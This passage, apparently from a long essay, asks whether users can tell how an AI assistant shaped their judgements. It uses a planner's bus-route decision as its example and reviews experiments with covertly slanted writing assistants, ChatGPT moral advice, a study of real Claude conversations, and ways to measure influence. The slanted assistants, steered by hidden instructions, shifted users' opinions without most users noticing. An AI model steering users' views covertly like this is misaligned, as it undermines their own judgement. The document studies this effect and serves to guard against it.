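A three-word idea that took a minute to produce is easy to lose track of among 39 others. The planner had four options and one criterion, and thought about them for weeks, so they might remember more clearly the moment when the assistant proposed the vans. The planner could also look up the old conversations, which participants could not. The form of the question probably inflated the errors too, because participants had to choose between two answers for every solution they recognised. Perfect and Stark's students could leave blanks, and they listed only about 13% of the improved ideas from other people as their own. If asked an open question, the planner may make false claims at a rate lower than 62.3%.

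In the AI condition, participants had to paste text from the chatbot, a small model (GPT-4.1 mini), and could then only delete parts of it. This gave the researchers a clear record of the source, but users outside the experiment argue with suggestions, combine them and retype them. According to the source monitoring account, that extra effort should make an AI's idea feel more like the user's own. It also makes it less clear whose idea it was. Even in the experiment, a participant could have typed their own idea into the chatbot and pasted back its version. An answer of "on my own" would then have counted as an error, even though it was not entirely false.

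The source questions also covered only solutions that participants remembered working on. Users forget some exchanges in long projects altogether, and the planner may have forgotten the conversation on day 1. In that case the planner would have no reason to wonder where the criterion came from, and normally nobody interrupts the work to ask. Elliman describes experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks in which people made more source errors while busy thinking up new solutions, and fewer when told to pay close attention to where their ideas came from. On day 15 the planner is busy with the recommendation, and nobody has told them to pay attention to where their ideas came from.

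In the experiments by Hollins and colleagues, errors rose steeply between the first day and the seventh, and Perfect and Stark report that a longer delay strengthens the effect of improving an idea. Neither result shows how much worse memory gets by day 21, or whether the decline levels off.

Most of the evidence on improved ideas comes from one research group, at the University of Plymouth, and its participants were largely students. A replication with other models and a study of experts doing their own work would both help, but neither seems to have appeared yet. The nearest thing to evidence on long expert work is a 1979 series of studies by Ross and Sicoly, cited by Hollins and colleagues. It included supervisors and students judging their own contributions to a thesis. Across the series, people tended to credit themselves with most of the joint work, so two partners' shares often added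 up to more than 100%. These people had worked together on real projects, but they were estimating their share of the work, not recalling who came up with a particular idea.

Expertise could make people worse at remembering which ideas were theirs. One of Zindulka and colleagues' participants found the ocean plastic ideas easy to attribute, and remembered most of them as their own, because they knew a lot about the topic. The participant was inferring from plausibility that the ideas were theirs, and the planner could do the same with any sensible idea about transport.

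### What happened on day 9

The planner's rewrite on day 9 was good practice, but it put the AI's idea into the planner's own words. Participants most often lost track of an idea's source with this combination, shown in the second row of the table. By day 15 the planner could sincerely present the vans as their own idea, whether or not the assistant had also changed what they thought a good bus service was. If a rule asked people to declare their AI use afterwards, some people would make the same sincere mistake.

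Zindulka and colleagues suggest keeping workflows consistent where people have to rely on memory, since participants remembered sources better when the idea and the sentence came from the same one. For the planner, this would mean either refusing the assistant's ideas or letting it write the report. Letting it write the report would help the planner remember where an idea came from, but the planner would understand the idea less well, which seems worse than forgetting its source.

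They also suggest annotating drafts with where the ideas came from, which takes much less effort. Before the rewrite, the planner could put two lines at the top of the new document: "Vans: assistant's list, day 3. Cost per passenger: assistant's proposal, day 1." The day-3 alternatives log, if the planner kept one, already contains both entries. The timing matters because on day 9 the planner can still copy these facts from the old draft and the transcripts, but by day 21 they may see no reason to check.

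## How an assistant's framing becomes the user's own view

Suppose the planner did write those two lines on day 9 and still has them on day 21. They can then tell the county official exactly what the assistant proposed and when. The official might ask whether the proposals made any difference, and the planner might reply that they would have judged the route by cost per passenger anyway. Neither the notes nor source memory can show whether that is true, because someone can remember every exchange with an assistant and still not know that one of those exchanges changed their judgement.

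### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for 508 of these writers and bad for the other 491. (The writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues later analysed for *Reactive Writers* appear to come from this experiment.)

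In a survey afterwards, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way. Both shifts were small, around a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took only about six minutes.

Few writers noticed the slant. Among those the assistant agreed with, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. Only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second said it had inspired or changed their argument.

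Another result bears on the planner's "anyway". Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion at the start might have committed people to it. They assigned the assistants at random, so these answers should have been about the same in every group, but they differed by 14% of a standard deviation, in the direction of the assistants' slants. The difference is small, and the researchers treat it as a flaw in their measure. But it is also what one would expect if some people had changed their minds and then believed they had always held the new view.

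It is less clear how the assistants changed people's opinions. The posts were slanted from the first sentence, whereas they should have drifted gradually towards the assistants' side if the assistants had persuaded writers one argument at a time. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing itself may have changed opinions, because people partly infer what they think from what they have just written. This would also help explain why so few noticed. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

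### The 2026 experiments and the failed warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments, both preregistered, with 2,582 participants in total.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group wrote without the assistant but first read a fixed list of its arguments. In a survey afterwards, the researchers mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

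People who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. About 30% of them had accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions had shifted too. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this subgroup is not a random sample. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant had accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from its position, which makes their shift more striking.

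The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the information in its suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the slanted views into their own writing. But a list is also easy to skim, whereas the assistant's suggestions kept appearing and continued the writer's own sentences. The experiment shows that the way arguments reach people matters, but it doesn't establish exactly why.

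The second experiment had 1,097 participants, and this time the researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The assistant leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it shifted from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not.

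Awareness of the assistant's influence was as low as in 2023. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most of them denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

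One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that people warned of a slant don't know what to correct. Readers warned about a false claim can reject that claim, but a slant runs through many sentences that each look reasonable, so they have to work out which of their own thoughts to discount and by how much. A notice on the planner's screen on day 1 that the assistant might be biased would not have singled out cost per passenger.

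Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestions as people write. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the first idea was his. The planner could likewise have written down criteria before asking the assistant how to approach the decision. These experiments tested neither measure and covered only short-term effects. Nobody yet knows whether such shifts last for weeks or grow when someone uses the same assistant every day.

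### Explaining one's own judgement

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews earlier research and proposes that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, or unaware that they responded to it. They can also know about both and miss the connection. The planner could easily know that the assistant proposed the criterion and that the report uses it, but not realise that one led to the other.

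Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by choosing a cause that seems plausible, based on what they already believe about why people do things, rather than by observing the actual cause. The explanation may be correct, but only in the way that an outsider's guess may be. In one of their examples, people who believed they had taken a drug put up with stronger electric shocks, yet few mentioned the drug when explaining why.

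Critics attacked both the evidence and the conclusion. The drug example relied on unpublished data. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and incomplete, and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the researchers expected. It also questions an important piece of evidence, that outside observers often name the same causes as the participants. Both groups could have been guessing from the same theories, but their explanations would also match if the participants had observed the real cause and the observers had guessed it.

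Other critics reanalysed one of the experiments behind the argument and found evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They proposed studying under what conditions people have this access, rather than whether they have it at all. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are valuable data when researchers combine them with other evidence. Researchers disagree less about explanations that people give only afterwards, when they are prone to forget and invent things. The planner's answer on day 21 would be one of these explanations.

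So Nisbett and Wilson probably went too far if they meant that people never know why they judged as they did. A narrower version of their argument still casts doubt on the planner's answer. If asked why the report uses cost per passenger, the planner might say that the county's budget is tight and that the measure is common in the field. Both reasons may be true, but a colleague who had never seen the day-1 conversation could give the same ones, so they are weak evidence of what led the planner to choose the measure.

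Some people who deny being influenced may be right. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people with a favourable view by ten percentage points. Most of those who used it might have given the same answer without it, so many of the denials could have been accurate. Testing the denials requires a way to check whether they can all be true at once.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

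In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that an assistant's advice can influence a user's moral judgment. They used two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five others from a runaway trolley. The person deciding can either divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person or, in the other version, push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before judging, participants read advice written by ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. They recruited 1,851 people and analyzed the answers of the 767 who could later identify both the source of the advice and what it recommended.

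The advice changed people's judgements in both versions. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger, 63% of participants thought pushing was right, and when it recommended against pushing, 25% did. Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would.

That figure alone does not prove anyone wrong, since advice leaves many people's answers unchanged. Better evidence comes from the judgements participants thought they would have made without the advice. Each person read randomly assigned advice, so if people could discount its effect, these hypothetical judgements would have been about the same whichever way the advice went. But the hypothetical judgements still varied with the advice, in most cases about as much as the real ones did. People discounted part of the effect only in the bridge version with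 the supposed moral advisor. These results show that participants as a group underestimated the influence of the advice, though not which individuals were mistaken.

Participants were more ready to see the influence of advice on others than on themselves. Only 67% said that the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

The size of the effect varies between studies. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared the answers of 1,814 people in Japan who received similar advice with those of 111 people who received none. The advice influenced judgements about diverting the trolley but had no significant effect in the bridge version, where the American study had found a large effect. The group without advice was small and had answered a different set of questionnaires, so the comparison is rough.

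It also matters to the planner whether people follow the reasons in a piece of advice or just the advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people and gave about half of them the advice without reasons. The table shows how many thought it was right to push the stranger.

| Source of the advice | Reasons included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
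|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The reasons made no significant difference, though they do seem to have made the advice look more plausible. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 when it came with reasons and 3.49 when it didn't. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and justify their judgement afterwards.

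By contrast, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that an AI had more influence when it gave reasons. Their 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, some of them after hearing what they thought was an AI but was actually a hidden operator playing recordings. With a sentence or two of justification, the "AI" moved people's answers about as much as a unanimous group of other people did. It moved them much less when it gave only its verdict.

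The participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the group under pressure from other people, more than half of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People under social pressure agreed aloud without believing what they said, but those who heard the AI's reasons seem to have accepted the answers as their own. One participant said afterwards, "I felt that the authorship was mine". The experiment had around 40 people per group and used a simulated AI, so it is weaker evidence than Krügel and colleagues' on whether reasons matter. But it suggests that people can hear an AI's view, move towards it and still feel that the decision is entirely theirs.

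### The argument from good reasons

Someone could accept all of these findings and see nothing wrong. If an assistant offers a good reason and the user changes their mind because of it, the user has learned something. People also learn from teachers, books and colleagues, usually without being able to say afterwards what they would have thought otherwise. Anyone can check a reason, no matter who supplied it. If the vans do cost 240 euros a day, it hardly matters that the assistant found the figure.

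The best recent evidence for this view comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it with reasons and evidence, and rated their confidence again. The first of two experiments had 1,290 participants and varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The table leaves out two variants that changed only how the researchers measured belief.

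| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

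Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. In the second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat on an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the person's belief lowered it by 11.8 points.

Participants whose belief had fallen mostly said that facts, evidence and logic had persuaded them. The experiment supports this explanation, although Nisbett and Wilson would have reason to be suspicious of it because it sounds so plausible. Most of the effect disappeared when the AI could no longer use facts and reasoning. Participants could therefore both identify the AI's influence and check it.

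Telling people about the AI's aim made no clear difference. Their confidence in their theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for people who weren't told. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so a warning might have removed a good part of the effect without the researchers being able to tell. Still, most of the people who were told knew what the AI was trying to do and became less sure of their theory anyway.

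This seems reassuring, although it also seems similar to the failed warnings in the co-writing experiments, which were alarming. A failed warning doesn't prove manipulation, because a good argument stays good after someone learns why the AI is making it. A reasonable person might therefore be just as persuaded with a warning as without one.

Studies that varied the reasons people were given offer mixed support for the idea that good reasons are what persuade them. The conspiracy study fits this idea well, because taking the reasons away removed most of the effect. The co-writing experiment fits only partly, because people who got the arguments as a list changed their views less than people who wrote with the assistant. The 2025 trolley study hardly fits, because the reasons made no difference.

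### Criteria, omissions and tone

Even when people do respond to reasons, checking each one may not reveal how the assistant selected them. A writer could confirm that every argument for standardised testing is true without coming across an argument against it. Similarly, the planner's four options on day 3 were all real, but they did not include the school bus.

A verdict without reasons gives the user even less to check. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had biased. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, although it gave no reason. Following a system one believes to be accurate can be sensible, but the planner who dropped the merger because the assistant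 called it "impractical" learned nothing about the merger that anyone could verify.

An answer's tone can also affect what the user believes. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people believed something, but led fewer people to switch sides. A more confident tone gives the reader no additional reasons to believe a claim, though greater detail may give better ones.

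The hardest case is the criterion from day 1, cost per passenger. The planner can check that the vans cost 6 euros per passenger and the bus 10, and both figures are right. Checking them makes the recommendation feel well supported, but it doesn't test whether cost per passenger was the right measure.

Someone who defends the argument from good reasons could rightly answer that people can debate a criterion too. The bus costs 360 euros a day more than the vans and carries 20 more people, or 18 euros for each additional passenger. The county could debate whether to pay that so those 20 people can still travel, but the question never comes up if the report compares the options only by cost per passenger.

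So the argument from good reasons applies to the criterion only once someone has stated it as a choice that needs defending. Until then, nobody has given a reason that can be checked, and a planner who has come to see cost per passenger as what the question means is the least likely to give one.

### Real conversations with Claude

The assistants in the co-writing experiments were deliberately slanted, so the experiments can't show how often users adopt an assistant's judgement in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) looked for signs of users doing so in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The harms it studied were false beliefs, value judgements that don't reflect the user's own values, and actions that go against those values.

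In one of their examples, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They know the facts and believe the forest matters, but a conversation with an AI pushes them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. The planner in the bus route case may have gone through something similar on day 1, when a question about a public service became a question about cost.

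Such a change is very hard to find in a transcript, which seldom shows what the user valued beforehand. Sharma, McCain and colleagues therefore measured mainly the potential for harm. A smaller Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. For value judgements, the highest rating meant that the user systematically handed moral decisions to Claude. The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret.

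The study gives a good idea of how often users openly hand over their judgement. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases involving value judgements. Users in the moderate and severe cases nearly always asked for Claude's verdict, often on people in their own lives, and rarely pushed back. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, the highest rate of any topic.

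The researchers found signs of actual harm from false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and from actions in 0.018%, but none from value judgements. They warn against reading this as good news, because their method could detect such harm only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who has sincerely adopted Claude's judgement has no reason to mention it, because they don't regret it.

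The researchers would almost certainly have missed the planner's case. The first filter might well have discarded the planner's question on day 1 because it was an ordinary work question. The researchers could also analyse only single conversations, for privacy reasons, so they could not have linked that question to the planner's firm opinion on day 15.

User ratings would not have exposed the problem either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average.

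## Measuring influence without asking the user

To find out whether the planner's conclusion depended on the assistant, we would have to compare it with what the same planner would have concluded alone. A model can start again without the assistant's suggestions, as in the removal test, but the planner can't, so any measure of influence needs a substitute for the conclusion the planner would have reached. Researchers have used a language model's probabilities, the user's earlier opinion, and the conclusions of other people who worked without the assistant.

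These substitutes don't rely on users to explain what influenced them, which people do badly even in minor matters. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 comparisons between two emails, choosing the one they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked urgency as the most important factor, narrowly ahead of the effort of writing. Their choices were fairly strongly related to effort but unrelated to urgency. The study is about wanting help rather than being influenced by it, but it is a reason to look at what people do as well as what they report.

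### How much of a text comes from the prompt

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much of the information in an AI-written text came from the person's prompt. It uses "information" in the technical sense, in which a less probable text contains more information.

```
human contribution = I(x;y) / I(y)

where I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x)
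```

- x is the person's prompt, and y is the text the AI produced.
- I(y) is the information in the text when the model has no prompt. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly this text.
- I(y|x) is the information that remains once the model has the prompt.
- I(x;y) is the difference between them, which is the part of the text's information that the prompt accounts for.

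A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the text's information in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Suppose a text contains 200 bits without the prompt and 120 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 80 bits, so the human contribution is 80 / 200 = 0.4. This score will be close to 1 if someone pastes in a finished draft and asks for a spelling check, and close to 0 if a one-line request produces a long article.

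To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had models polish complete texts or write new ones from a summary, a title or a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order, as they should. Three human raters then compared 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and chose the one with more human contribution. The majority choice agreed with the scores in 95.93% of pairs.

The raters' agreement with the score is limited evidence because Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the raters' instructions defined human contribution as the same ratio of information that the formula calculates. The agreement shows that the score follows this definition, but not that the definition captures whose ideas a text expresses. The researchers also caution against equating the score with creativity or originality.

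The formula has a more serious flaw in long projects, which is that it counts everything in the prompt as the human's contribution, wherever the user got it. Suppose the planner finishes rewriting the case on day 9, pastes it into the chat and asks for a more polished version.

| Exchange | I(y) | I(y\|x) | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the planner asks how to approach the decision, and the assistant proposes cost per passenger | 400 bits | 360 bits | 0.10 |
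| Day 9: the planner pastes in the rewritten case, and the assistant polishes it | 2,000 bits | 200 bits | 0.90 |

The day-9 prompt contains the assistant's criterion and vans, and both now count as the planner's contribution. As a project goes on, users probably repeat more of the assistant's earlier answers in their prompts, so the scores could rise even if users contribute nothing new.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that any text can come from a prompt with nearly 100% human contribution if the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. They offer a second version that ignores the prompt and estimates the minimum a person must have supplied. It assumes that some prompt made the text fairly predictable, sets a limit on how much surprise could remain per token, and attributes any information above that limit to a person. This version agreed with the raters on 92.87% of the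 same pairs. But like the method of Sharma, Joachims and Dean, it can't show who thought of an obvious criterion.

One could also fix the original formula by giving the model the assistant's earlier replies and calculating how much the new prompt adds to them. The planner would then get little credit for repeating "cost per passenger". But this would require every earlier conversation. It would also credit the criterion to the assistant even if the planner had used it for 20 years, because the calculation shows what makes a text predictable to a model, not what the planner's judgement depended on.

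### Opinions recorded in stages

A more direct approach is to record what someone thinks before and after they see the AI's contribution. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. For numerical answers, researchers often divide the change in the person's answer by the gap between their first answer and the advice. If the planner expects the vans to carry 50 people a day, the assistant says 40, and the planner settles on 44, the planner has moved 6 out of 10, or 60%.

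The design also works with experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, experts gave their own first judgement only slightly more weight than the AI's recommendation when making their final assessment. They moved towards the AI's recommendation whether it would have improved or worsened their assessment, and this effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, used three stages to compare an AI summary with the material it summarised. Their 278 participants, all in the United States, judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags:

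1. Participants saw the seller's description of a product. They rated how they felt about it and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, each on a five-point scale.
2. They read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and gave both ratings again.
3. They read whichever of the two they had not yet seen, and gave the ratings a third time.

The influence of a source is the rating after it minus the rating before it. For negative material, the researchers reversed the sign, so a positive number always means the rating moved in the direction of the source. If someone's rating drops from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the summary's influence is 2.

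The summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews. The study's estimates imply that, from an average starting rating, a summary moved people's feelings about a product by about 0.9 points if they read it first and 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries were also more influential than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, so they had less room to raise their rating.

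If two sources agree, the one that comes first can get most of the credit, and the second may change nothing even if it would have been just as influential alone. A before-and-after comparison of the day-15 conversation would show no influence, because the planner's "before" opinion already included what the assistant had contributed on days 1 and 3. A useful record therefore has to start before the planner's first exchange with the assistant.

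Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the sources by how helpful they had been, and compared these rankings with the measured changes.

| Helpfulness ranking compared with measured influence | Intention to buy | Feelings about the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking agreed with the more influential source | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| Reviews ranked higher, but the summary had more influence | 27.8% | 28.3% |
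| Summary ranked higher, but the reviews had more influence | 4.8% | 5.5% |

In more than a quarter of cases, the AI summary influenced people more than their own ranking implied. The researchers conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That may be right, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, and participants ranked helpfulness rather than influence. Someone could know that the summary changed their rating and still find the reviews more helpful because they were more specific. The lopsided errors are also less surprising because participants ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, which left few chances to overestimate its influence.

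### Felt influence and changed decisions

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) avoided the ambiguity about helpfulness by asking people how much the AI had influenced them and separately measuring how far their decisions had moved. The 240 participants had all invested in the stock market. They ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

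For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, including their job, income and household. It drew on the same evidence about the companies in both groups. (The researchers also varied whether the AI matched the participant's style of communication, which had no clear effect.)

The distance between two rankings was the total number of places the companies had moved. If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, then A and B are each one place off, so the distance is 2. If the participant ends with the AI's ranking, the distance falls to 0 and the movement towards the AI is 2. The largest possible distance for three companies is 4.

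| Measure | General arguments | Personalised arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influence, from 1 to 7 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personalised arguments changed more rankings, and people reported feeling more influenced. But seven other ratings, such as how correct, trustworthy or intelligent the AI seemed, did not detectably change. A company that surveyed its users only about trust and quality would have missed the effect.

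The group averages suggest that people had some sense of being influenced, but the evidence about individuals is less clear. Participants who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, with a correlation of 0.40, but their starting distance had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation of 0.12 with how influenced they felt. Part of the first correlation is arithmetic, because someone who already agrees with the AI can't move closer to it.

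The result also depended on the measure. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and researchers calculated how far these ratings shifted towards the AI's favourite and away from its last choice. The average shift was 27.4 points with general arguments and 27.6 with personalised ones. Someone who had recorded only these ratings would have concluded that personalisation made no difference. The planner therefore has reason to write down the criterion and the order of the options, as well as a level of confidence in the vans.

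People can change their minds without an AI's help, so a before-and-after record also needs to allow for ordinary drift. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, included a control group that had no such conversation. Their opinions stayed very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two measurements. The planner's three weeks include meetings, phone calls and new passenger figures, so more drift seems likely.

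Rahman and colleagues had no group without an AI, but their design deals with much of this problem. If participants had changed their rankings for reasons unrelated to the AI, they should have moved away from its assigned ranking about as much as towards it, and the average movement would have been close to zero. Instead, they moved almost one place towards it on average, even with general arguments, so the conversations must have had an effect.

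### Random assignment

Researchers can apply the same logic to the use of an assistant as a whole by randomly choosing who may use one, or for which questions. On average, the groups then differ only in access to the assistant, so that access caused any reliable difference between their conclusions.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how hard this has become in practice. It used the same method to study a different question, how much AI speeds up programmers. Fifty-seven experienced developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 15% less time to 9% more.

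METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. An experiment on people's conclusions would probably face the same reluctance and lose the heavy users whose reliance on an assistant matters most.

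Randomly assigning questions can also hide the assistant's influence when ideas carry over from one question to another. Suppose the planner has 40 bus routes to review and tosses a coin to decide which ones to discuss with the assistant. Once the assistant has suggested judging one route by cost per passenger, the planner can apply that measure to all the others. Decisions about the two sets of routes would then look alike, and the comparison would suggest that the assistant had little influence even though it had shaped every decision. Randomly assigning people instead of routes avoids this if they don't talk to each other, but it requires many more planners.

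Even a perfect experiment would give only an average, but the county wants to know about one recommendation. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) illustrates this problem with the example of a medicine that raises children's chance of good health from one third to two thirds. The medicine works, but these figures don't show whether it is the reason a particular child is healthy, since that child might have been healthy without it.

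The same calculation is possible for planners. A very large experiment might show that 60 of every 100 planners with an assistant recommend vans, compared with 30 of every 100 without one. If the assistant never put anyone off vans, 30 of those 60 planners would have recommended them anyway, and the other 30 recommendations depended on the assistant. The chance that any one of the 60 recommendations depended on it is then 50%. But the assistant may also have put some planners off vans. In the extreme case, the 30 who would have recommended vans without the assistant are all among the 40 who rejected them after using it, so all 60 recommendations depended on it. The experiment's results would be the same in both cases, so the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

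| Recommend vans with the assistant | Recommend vans without it | Chance that one such recommendation depended on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 50% to 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 17% to 83% |

In the table's second row, the assistant has a modest average effect, and we can learn very little from the experiment about any single planner. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives a rule for the simpler case in which the assistant never prevents anyone from reaching the conclusion. In that case, the chance that someone who reached the conclusion with the assistant would not have reached it without the assistant is at least 50% only if the assistant at least doubles the share of people who reach it.

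More evidence can narrow these ranges. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) combines experimental data, observations of what people do outside experiments, and partial knowledge of what causes what. Knowing the intermediate steps, such as whether a planner adopted the assistant's criterion, can also help, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* finds that it may narrow the range only modestly, even under ideal conditions.

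### A protocol for the bus route

The planner can't run an experiment on hundreds of colleagues, but can use part of each of these methods. The protocol below is inferred from the evidence, and none of these studies tested it over weeks of work.

1. Before the first exchange with the assistant, the planner writes down the question, the criterion for judging it, any options that come to mind, and a leaning with a confidence from 0 to 100.
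2. On days 3, 9, 15 and 21, the planner answers the same questions again without looking at the earlier entries. They then compare the entries and note what happened in between.
3. Before the report goes out, a colleague who has not seen the transcripts or the draft works on the same question from the same evidence, without the assistant.

Suppose the first three entries the planner looks at are these:

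| Entry | Criterion | Leaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | How many people can still travel | Fewer buses | 50 |
| Day 3 | Cost per passenger | On-demand vans | 60 |
| Day 15 | Cost per passenger | On-demand vans | 85 |

The criterion changed between the first entry and day 3, so the planner knows which conversations to reread. The entries also show that the firm opinion of day 15 developed from a change made two weeks earlier. If the planner had already written "cost per passenger" in the first entry, they would have good evidence that the criterion was their own, even though the assistant also proposed it. A blank first entry would be harder to interpret, because it would show that the planner had no criterion before the assistant suggested one, but not which one they would have chosen by day 21.

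That last gap remains even with a full set of entries, because the planner's view before using the assistant may differ from the view they would have reached without it. The colleague's work is a rough substitute for that second view. The costs in the next table are guesses.

| Step | What it identifies | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | The planner's view before any influence from these conversations | How that view would have developed | About 15 minutes |
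| Repeated entries | When the question, criterion or leaning changed | Whether the assistant, new data or a meeting caused the change | About 10 minutes each |
| Independent rework | What a similar person concludes without the assistant | Whether this planner would have concluded the same | At least a day of a colleague's time |

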